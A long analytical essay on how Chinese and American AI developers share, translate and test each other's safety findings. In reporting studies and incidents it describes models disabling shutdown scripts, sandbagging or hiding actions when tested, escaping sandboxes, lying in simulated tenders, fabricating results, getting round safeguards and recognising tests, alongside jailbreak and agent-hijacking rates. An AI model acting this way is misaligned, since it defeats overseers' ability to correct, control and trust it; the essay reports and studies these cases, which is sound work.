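American developers can't learn from results that Chinese developers don't share. In October 2026, California-based SemiAnalysis published a count of safety results from nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express reports the main figures, which cover models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

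| Releases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 857 | 100% |
| With a published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases fit neither main group, and press accounts don't explain why.

SemiAnalysis collected 741 product models and 116 research models and searched their model cards, launch notes and technical reports. According to Arab48, a release counted only if the company had published a number or a substantive conclusion about a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities, not just a general statement that it had tested the model. DeepSeek, for example, says publicly that it evaluates its models and attacks them to find weaknesses, but this doesn't tell another developer what it found.

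This method makes the share look low because SemiAnalysis did not apply a result for one model to its other versions. A company that releases eight sizes of a model and publishes tests for only the largest is counted as having published tests for one model out of eight. The firm warns against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name and divide their models differently. It also says that finding no result doesn't prove a company did no tests.

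The count could miss results that someone other than the developer published, such as the Fudan study and possibly tests by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that the institute invited companies to submit models for testing in June and July 2026 and planned to publicise the results. Even a complete count of test results might leave out ROME's behaviour, which the team discovered by accident during training.

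Two of SemiAnalysis's findings are more worrying than the headline figure. For 22 of the 31 releases with results, the results became available only after launch, too late for anyone who had already downloaded an open-weight model. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together, which are the dangerous-capability results an American developer would most want to see.

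### What American developers leave out

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its count can't show how much more they publish. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued system cards or safety reports for some major launches. A count of every American release, including small and experimental models, would probably also include many releases without either document.

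Independent graders rate the leading American companies higher than the Chinese ones, but still give them mediocre grades. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* covers the December 2025 edition of an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. No company scored a B or better, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored in the D range. The reviewers praised China's mandatory incident reporting, but reports filed with Chinese officials don't reach American developers unless someone publishes them. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again ranked first overall, partly for its relatively strong transparency, while OpenAI led on risk assessment.

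Even when American developers publish a test result, they may not include enough detail for a foreign team to repeat the test. Pan and colleagues complained in 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not described their agent scaffolds in enough detail. The omission mattered because a small change in the scaffold might explain why the Fudan systems succeeded where the American ones had failed. Developers may have good reasons to withhold such details, but without them a Chinese developer has to take the reassuring result on trust.

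OpenAI also redacted parts of the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the redacted material wasn't important to their conclusions, but a reader in China has to rely on their judgement.

The largest omissions probably concern models that are never released to the public and so never get a system card. An internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the company would have had no launch or victim to prompt it to publish anything about them.

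## Chinese-language safety research and who reads it abroad

An American engineer who reads only English can follow much of China's technical work on AI safety. The Fudan and Alibaba teams wrote their papers in English, as Chinese researchers who want foreign readers usually do. Material published only in Chinese comes mostly from officials, state research institutes and companies writing for other Chinese organisations. It includes draft standards, test reports, court and regulator notices, and company posts on the messaging app WeChat. Some of it describes faults in particular Chinese models, or the failures that regulators expect companies to prevent.

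### The Framework and the documents around it

The best-known Chinese document on AI risk is available in English. On 14 September 2026, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which has 48 pages of Chinese text followed by an English version. The committee also supplied the English text of the first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Carnegie Endowment (2025) called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and read the second edition as a comprehensive account of how Chinese experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

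The Framework's warnings about models that take unauthorised permissions and deceive testers come in a passage on models that break rules to complete a task. The passage also mentions getting past protections and refusing users' instructions. A box beside the passage gives three cases from industry reports, without naming a company:

- A model that was told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working.
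- A model that noticed it was being tested deliberately did worse, or concealed what it had done, to get a more favourable result.
- A model that wanted a higher test score escaped its isolated environment and broke into real systems outside.

The third case closely matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It doesn't fit Alibaba's ROME, which mined cryptocurrency and wasn't trying to raise a score. TC260 therefore probably took the Hugging Face attack into account before it finished the text. Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, had already warned on 1 September about models that leave their sandboxes and attack real production systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

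TC260 lists two weaknesses of open-weight models: users can remove their safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards.

Documents related to the Framework are harder to read from abroad. Three days after the Framework's release, the state radio website 央广网 carried an interview with Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's data and technology centre, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). He says China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. An American company that builds products on Chinese open-weight models would want to know that.

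Other documents reach English readers only as summaries. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, publishes an English-language newsletter called *AI Safety in China*. One issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, summarises a 90-page report on AI agents in which a major standards body maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards.

Some of the most specific findings come from CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. ChinAI has translated a November 2025 CAICT report on tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". The report also describes a fault that Peking University researchers found in DeepSeek's R1. If a user typed "The distance between two paths in a tree", the model could keep reasoning indefinitely, and random characters sometimes had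 the same effect. An attacker could use prompts like these to tie up a company's computers, so any developer of reasoning models has reason to test its own models with them. But CAICT anonymised most of its results, so foreign readers often can't tell which model failed.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English writing on AI, "safety" usually means preventing a system from doing harm, while "security" means protecting the system, or the country, from attackers. The Framework's cover uses *anquan* in both senses, and the official English version has "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name and "Safety" in the title.

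Other translators choose differently. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* uses "security", and DataGuidance's *China* (2024) uses both words for the same document in one short notice. AI Safety in China's list of TC260's priorities for 2026 uses "security" for the grading of applications and "safety" for agents. These choices may all be reasonable, but someone who searches in English for Chinese work on "AI safety" will miss whatever a translator has called "security".

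*Anquan* also covers political control. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on six risks from AI. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use deepfakes and machine-written posts to spread rumours and threaten China's system and ideology. The effect of American models on cyberattacks came second. The Framework is similarly broad. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a column on the Korean news site OhmyNews, contrasts the American debate, which centres on how powerful models are, with a Chinese list that also includes ideological security, cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions.

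The Framework also lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent *anquan* risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. An English reader would find this unremarkable in a document about security, but in one about safety it looks as if Beijing has inserted a trade complaint.

Test results can be ambiguous for the same reason. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". An American safety team can't tell from that description alone whether the reasoning was about explosives or Tiananmen Square.

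### One phrase, two translations

The Framework's passage on rule-breaking models includes the phrase 绕过安全防护 (*raoguo anquan fanghu*). It can be translated as either "get round safety protections" or "get round security protections", because *anquan* can mean safety or security.

| Translation | What an English reader would probably picture | Who would act on it |
|---|---|---|
| "bypass safety safeguards" | The model ignores its training to refuse harmful requests | The team that trains the model |
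| "circumvent security protections" | The model gets past a firewall, a password or a sandbox | The team that runs the servers |

A company that relied on the first translation might test the model's refusals without tightening security on its servers. If it relied on the second, it might tighten security but keep training a model that looks for ways to escape.

The context slightly favours the second translation. The phrase comes right after a mention of taking system permissions without authorisation. TC260 also uses a different term, 安全护栏 ("guardrails"), one paragraph earlier, where it describes attackers tricking a model into producing illegal content. But the next item in the list is deceiving testers, which is a failure of alignment. The committee may well have meant both, in which case "get round protections" is the best translation because it covers both meanings.

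Official translations can mislead as well. The Framework has a category, 衍生, for risks that follow from AI's wider effects on society. The English table of contents lists these as "secondary" risks where the Framework describes them and "derivative" risks where it proposes remedies. A reader could easily take the two terms for separate categories and conclude that TC260 had offered no remedy for "secondary" risks.

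### How much there is to read

In May 2024, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety and identified 11 key research groups. Concordia noticed growing attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse, but less work on interpreting the inner workings of large models. The count is now more than two years old, and it doesn't measure how much foreigners read these papers.

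Citations would be a better measure of neglect. Suppose Chinese groups wrote 30% of one year's safety papers but received 10% of the citations in American safety papers the next year. American authors would be citing them at a third of the rate expected if nationality made no difference. Differences in quality or subject might explain part of such a gap, as might authors' tendency to cite people they know. The comparison would also miss standards and test reports, which academics seldom cite even if they have read them.

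*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares American and Chinese positions in 44 government and company documents, about two-thirds of them Chinese. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or type of governance it discussed. Two of them then independently judged whether the two countries' positions on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy.

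That result suggests that American readers who skip Chinese documents because they expect different worries are mostly wrong. It depends on the labellers' judgement, though, and the team did not calculate how often they agreed. The documents also date from April 2024 or earlier, and the team left out think-tank reports and court decisions, so the study can't show how much useful detail those sources contain.

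Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says in the Reuters report on The Standard's website that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. According to AI Safety in China, for example, one state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

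### Why American readers miss it

Some Americans probably don't look for Chinese safety research because they expect to find little. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after China's main AI conference, describes Chinese frontier developers as generally treating safety as a matter of compliance rather than as research worth doing for its own sake, and says regulators concentrate on controlling content. SemiAnalysis also found that few Chinese releases come with safety results. These are fair reasons to expect little from the developers' own posts, but not to ignore universities and state institutes, which found the fault in R1 and tested the 15 models.

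Finding a document can be harder than translating it. Chinese institutions publish a lot on WeChat, and foreign search engines index its posts poorly. Even the official news agency's announcement of the Framework, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), cites the regulator's WeChat account as its source. An American could find that announcement because a national news site copied it, but no other site may copy a company's post about a fault in its own model.

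Specialists also overlook some Chinese safety research. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI and whose study of nuclear locks appears above, concluded in one issue that CAICT's safety tests were narrowing and now dealt largely with hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. He later found the institute's detailed tests of coding models and corrected himself. Ding translates Chinese writing on AI nearly every week, so if he can overlook these tests, an engineer at an American developer has little chance of finding them.

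Chinese institutions seem to follow English-language work more closely. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by more than 100 experts, came out in February 2026. Liu and Yuan (2026) reviewed it for a Fudan University research centre the same month in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. In May, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing cited the report in an essay on relations with the United States, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Chen's article named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

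These readers were academics and officials, so their reading habits are weak evidence of what engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot read. But English is the working language of AI research, so an engineer in Beijing can probably read an American system card without help, while most engineers in San Francisco would need a bilingual colleague or a translation to read a CAICT report.

### Newsletters and machine translation

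Much of the Chinese safety writing that reaches English-language readers comes through a few newsletters. Concordia AI's newsletter covered the Framework nine days after its release, and in October 2026 it reported on how DeepSeek limits reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. American developers have the same problem, so that report was directly useful to them. But the newsletter's audience may be small. A copy of *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) shows "over 1,000 subscribers". The number has probably grown since, and it is unclear how many subscribers work at AI companies.

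Newsletter readers' interests strongly influence what gets translated. Ding let his readers choose the subject that led him to CAICT's report, which had come out the previous year. The Beijing think tank's essay appeared on 13 May 2026, the day President Trump arrived in China, and five days later Bishop (2026), in *US-China summit outcomes; Constructive relationship of strategic stability; Taiwan; Putin to Beijing*, offered subscribers a full translation. Far more people want to read about US-China relations than about the safeguards on coding models, so a technical warning may take longer to get translated.

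Machine translation removes most of the work of reading Chinese safety research abroad. A developer could have a 90-page standards report in English within minutes, if someone knew the report existed and could check the important terms. People don't always check. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) still has the words "ChatGPT said:" above its summary, which suggests that nobody read the page carefully before publishing it. Its use of "security" isn't necessarily the chatbot's mistake, since the lawyers at Haynes Boone chose the same word.

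Ding translates *anquan* as "safety/security", which is clumsy but lets readers know that the Chinese word covers both meanings. A company using machine translation could get the same benefit by setting the software to leave *anquan* in Chinese and explain its likely meaning each time. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has called for the United States and China to hold talks on terminology. An agreed glossary would reveal almost nothing of commercial value.

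A developer could also have software search new Chinese documents for phrases narrower than *anquan*, which would bring up everything from censorship rules to chip supplies. The Framework's phrase for deceiving testers, 欺骗评测人员, would produce a far shorter list of results, which a bilingual employee could read in an afternoon.

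## Testing the other country's models and reporting the faults

American developers can download most Chinese models and test them without waiting for the Chinese companies to publish their own safety tests. Since January 2025, government institutes, security companies and rival developers have found faults in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Few testers have said they warned the Chinese developer first, and the Chinese developers have seldom replied in public. Chinese researchers also test American models, but they can check much less because the best ones are closed.

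### How an outside test works

The evaluator first has to obtain the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Z.ai couldn't see the questions or change the model during testing. But a company's own service may have filters that the downloaded model lacks, and CAISI warned that tests of safeguards might give different results on that service.

The wrong settings can make a good model look bad. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it used the settings Z.ai recommended and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. On the mathematics tests it also used a prompt written by Z.ai, and the model scored 5–10% lower without it. A careless or hostile evaluator could have left the prompt out, and few readers would have noticed.

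The evaluator also has to choose reference models, since a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how other models do on the same questions. Keeping some questions secret helps, because developers can't train on them.

The evaluator should tell the developer about any faults before publishing them. Security researchers normally warn a product's maker privately and allow time for a repair. People who have downloaded an open-weight model also need a public warning soon, because the developer can't repair their copies. Even a few days' notice would let the developer point out mistakes in the test. CAISI doesn't mention giving notice in its reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3, though it may have notified the developers privately.

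The speed of publication varies. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, 31 days after the model came out. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI took seven days and appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. A warning is especially useful before the weights are released, because the developer can still change every copy of the model.

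The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). That would leave almost no time to consult the developer.

### What the government institutes found

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) notes that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models instead of using DeepSeek's service.

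Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was still the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, including the later V3.1.

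CAISI has since published at least four more reports on Chinese models, one of them with UK AISI.

| Model | Published | Safeguards, security and political content tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, political content | Much weaker than American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Political content only | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in English |
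| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None | Capability and cost results only |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, cyber and biological requests | Mixed, but probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Whether safeguards stop cyberattacks | They did not |

CAISI has reported on both DeepSeek and Moonshot more than once, but it didn't repeat the earlier safety tests in the later reports. It compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but this doesn't show how any of them differs from R1. The reports therefore can't show whether either company fixed the problems CAISI had found.

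The GLM-5.2 assessment has the most useful detail for a developer. CAISI sent the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it build working attacks as an agent without stating a malicious purpose. Z.ai can infer that its safeguards respond more to how a request is worded than to what the model is doing.

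On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test is weak evidence about attacks on well-guarded companies. The results support UK AISI's separate finding, from a wider comparison of open-weight models, that the gap in cyber skills is now only months.

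For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated overall ability with a method from exam marking, which takes account of how hard each question is. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were higher by a factor of

10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14.

GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested a lag of about two months, not eight. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it couldn't have used the scores to pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

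### Company tests, especially of Qwen

Companies tested Chinese models before CAISI did. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to get DeepSeek's R1 to answer harmful requests. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported that the model blocked none of them. The security company CrowdStrike later reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a subject politically sensitive in China.

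Hirundo, a company that publishes modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, reported something similar in October 2026. According to *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026), the company found that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write vulnerable code for a "US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one. If this is a relative increase, the difference could be fairly small. For example, a model that wrote vulnerable code for the Chinese contractor 20% of the time would do so for the American one about 24% of the time. As of 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, had found no independent replication and no reply from the Qwen team.

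The Canadian developer Cohere reported a stranger fault the same month. It had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but it then tried to send a short piece of test text to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The test environment had no internet connection, so the attempt failed.

Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Critics quoted in The Indian Express's *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* thought it was probably a habit from training. If Alibaba's practice tasks routinely stored files on the company's servers, the model might have learned to put files there. The critics also objected that Cohere had investigated by typing the start of a network command and letting Qwen finish it, which encourages the behaviour instead of measuring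 how often it happens. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without a partly typed command, and it published its raw logs and a script for reproducing the behaviour.

IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* gives Cohere's estimate that the fault occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. That could still mean up to 100 attempts a week on a service that handles ten million actions a week. An evaluator who watched 1,000 actions would have at most about a 1% chance of seeing the fault, and would need to watch about 300,000 to have a 95% chance. This supports a finding by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, though a fault this rare would be equally hard to detect in an American model.

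Qwen has also been tested a good deal inside China. According to ChinAI, nine of the 15 models in CAICT's largely anonymised tests were Qwen models. Alibaba may know which of them failed, but a foreign company that builds on Qwen doesn't.

### The tests behind the Reuters report

In autumn 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. The Straits Times carries the report as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. Most of the institutions it names as being behind the main experiments were Chinese. Reuters found no evidence that an agent had independently escaped to the wider internet.

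In one experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University, the University of Nottingham Ningbo China and the Chinese company 360's AI security laboratory simulated a business tender. They told each agent what its product could do and what the customer wanted, then had the agents bid against each other. Agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 88% with Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. After the agents had learned from earlier rounds, the rates of deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points.

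One version of the prompt in the underlying paper, *Evolving Deception* (2026), told the agent to highlight its strengths. Another allowed it to misrepresent its product if that would help it win, so an agent that lies under that version is partly doing what it was told it could do. The figures that Reuters reported aren't separated by prompt version, so it is hard to tell from them how often these models would lie unprompted.

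The other experiment is more worrying because nobody invited the agents to deceive. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Many of the agents guessed, made up files or used another source instead of reporting the problem. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) quotes logs that make this hard to dismiss as ordinary error. One log recorded "Dose found: None", but the agent still gave a confident answer. Other agents took numbers from a different local file and presented them as coming from the official document.

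That finding is useful to any company that lets agents write reports, whichever country it is in. A developer could test for the fault by deleting a file the agent needs and checking whether the agent reports that it is missing.

### What the developers did

Reuters contacted four Chinese developers about its findings (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai), and none responded. Alibaba was also unavailable for comment on Cohere's test, but Reuters had asked outside office hours. Cohere ran the test on a Friday and published on the Monday, so Alibaba would have had only a weekend to investigate even if Cohere had told it at once.

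A company can act on a finding without replying to it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot say they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards. El Balad's *وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي الصينيون يتعلمون الخداع والتحايل على القيود* (2026), an Arabic account of the Reuters review, adds that Alibaba, Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi are setting up their own safety-evaluation teams. In September, DeepSeek disclosed that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get round safeguards, and that it had tightened access controls as a result. DeepSeek discovered this problem itself, but its response shows that it does fix some faults of the kind that foreign evaluators report.

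The best public evidence of improvement comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several areas, including blackmail scenarios. When warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but this fell to 2% when it was explicitly told to allow shutdown. DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

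DeepSeek might have made these improvements because of foreign criticism, its own tests or pressure from Chinese regulators. They also came after *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found earlier in 2026 that attackers could defeat V4 Pro's safeguards almost every time. Any attempt by DeepSeek to strengthen its protection against jailbreaks in response to CAISI's findings of September 2025 had not succeeded by then.

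A better score can also be misleading, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Fangcun said that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise tests. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months. To check whether a fault has gone, an evaluator would therefore need to rerun the original test and also try a version that looks more like ordinary work.

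For a time, Z.ai was more open than the others about software vulnerabilities. It published a list of those that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said were already public. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities probably influenced that decision.

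Chinese officials have been no more forthcoming. The Foreign Ministry and the internet regulator did not respond to Reuters, but in July officials from the regulator privately told a foreign diplomat that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind its leading American rivals. They evidently accept there is a gap, even if they think it is smaller than CAISI does.

### Whether the tests are fair

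Many of the evaluators stand to gain from a bad result. Cohere competes with Alibaba. Hirundo and Interpretic AI, which measured censorship in another Qwen model, both offer altered versions of Qwen that are supposed to fix the faults they found. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win, and its instructions include assessing "adversary AI systems". When it published the DeepSeek results in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An engineer at DeepSeek could reasonably dismiss that as advertising.

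Some Chinese commentators object to the whole practice. In their preface to a translation of the Center for a New American Security's report, published on Huxiu, the editors of the magazine 文化纵横 wrote that the report did not represent objective fact. They said that Americans were using supposed security threats to lobby their government to hold China back. The House committee's report partly supports their view, because it recommends both sharing information about threats and building an American alternative to Chinese models.

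An evaluator's motives don't make its results wrong, though, and CAISI has published findings that suited DeepSeek. In 2025 it reported that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Chinese researchers with no obvious wish to embarrass their own industry have also found serious faults in the same companies' models.

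The objection about unequal settings is stronger. When CAISI measured GLM-5.2's capabilities, it ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. When it measured safeguards, it turned the American ones back on and ran the Chinese models with no added filters. Both choices are reasonable, because the first test measures what a model can do and the second measures what someone who runs the model in its usual form would get. But both favour the American models, making them look more capable in the first test and safer in the second.

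CAISI could deal with this by also testing each Chinese model through its developer's own service. FAR.AI tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service and still got past the safeguards, so at least for that model, the missing filters probably don't explain the poor results.

Reporting political content together with security flaws makes it easier for a Chinese company to dismiss both. CAISI listed the repetition of Communist Party narratives as a shortcoming alongside hijacking and jailbreaks, and later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Foreign users have good reason to want to know this, but Chinese companies have to control political content, so Moonshot could hardly treat the result as a fault to repair.

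The comparisons on political content can also be lopsided. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news. NewsGuard tested five Chinese models, including Qwen, on ten false claims. In English, the models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time. NewsGuard tested Western models on only two of the ten. The difference between the Chinese and Western models was large enough that it is probably real, but two claims are too few to measure its size.

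Hirundo's code test is harder to dismiss as politics. If a model writes weaker code for some customers because of who they are, those customers have a security problem, whatever the cause. An evaluator that wanted Alibaba to act would do better to send that result separately from the questions about Taiwan, with the prompts and the flawed code included.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have found similar faults in American models. American and Chinese models gave similar results in the tender experiment, and agents of both kinds hid their failures in the Shanghai study. American developers could read these studies and the Fudan papers on self-replication without any contact with China.

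Closed access limits how much further such work can go.

| What the evaluator wants to do | Chinese open-weight model | American closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test without the developer seeing it | Yes | No |
| Remove safeguards to measure full ability | Yes | Only with the developer's help |
| Repeat the test on the same version years later | Yes | Only if the developer still offers it |
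| Study the model's inner workings | Yes | No |

The second row matters most for dangerous capabilities. CAISI measured the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. A Chinese institute would have to use the public versions, which keep those safeguards on, and might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. If it did, it would underestimate how soon Chinese models could become dangerous too. Western academics face a milder version of this problem. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that researchers who study attacks find it much harder to get.

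The bans on Chinese users make testing and reporting even harder. A Chinese evaluator might reach Claude or GPT through a foreign partner or a reseller, but would be reluctant to report a fault found by breaking the company's terms. Safety tests also involve thousands of automated questions, which an American company could mistake for an attempt at distillation. Chinese evaluators can freely test the models that American companies release for download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but new dangers are likely to appear first in stronger models.

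An American developer could reduce these problems without sharing its weights. It could let a named Chinese laboratory run an agreed set of tests through a monitored account, and promise not to penalise the laboratory for reporting what it found. China's vulnerability rules would allow the laboratory to report a security flaw to the American company.

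## Industry bodies on each side and whether they could exchange warnings

A developer that doesn't want to publish a finding or contact a rival directly could pass it to an industry association. American companies already do this among themselves through the Frontier Model Forum. China has several bodies that might serve as a counterpart, but only one is an association of AI companies. The Forum's members have also begun using it to share evidence against Chinese developers.

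### How the Frontier Model Forum shares findings

The Forum is a non-profit funded by membership fees, and its members' representatives sit on its board. Amazon and Meta have joined the four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), but xAI, another American frontier developer, was not a member as of June 2026.

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts the sharing to member companies and to three subjects:

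- **Weaknesses in models**, such as jailbreaks or training data that an attacker has poisoned.
- **Threats to models**, including who is trying to break into them and by what methods.
- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the ability to act without supervision.

The Forum spent about a year working out the terms with its members' lawyers and technical experts, because antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other and the companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. In the meantime, it tried a simpler approach. It made sure that the right researchers at the other companies heard about several jailbreaks published by Anthropic and reports on malicious users published by OpenAI, which they might otherwise have missed.

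The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the shared material to develop guidance and test data for dual-use questions in biology and cybersecurity. It says the exchange has made members' models safer but gives no figures that an outsider could check.

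The agreement clearly covers security vulnerabilities and dangerous-capability results. An alignment failure might count as a weakness, but the Forum's examples of weaknesses all involve an attacker. Sharing is also voluntary, so a member can keep quiet about an incident. For example, the agreement did not oblige OpenAI to tell the other members in May 2026 that its agents had reached the internet.

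### Evidence against Chinese companies

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help each other detect distillation that breaks their terms of service, especially by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part and pointed to a memo telling Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

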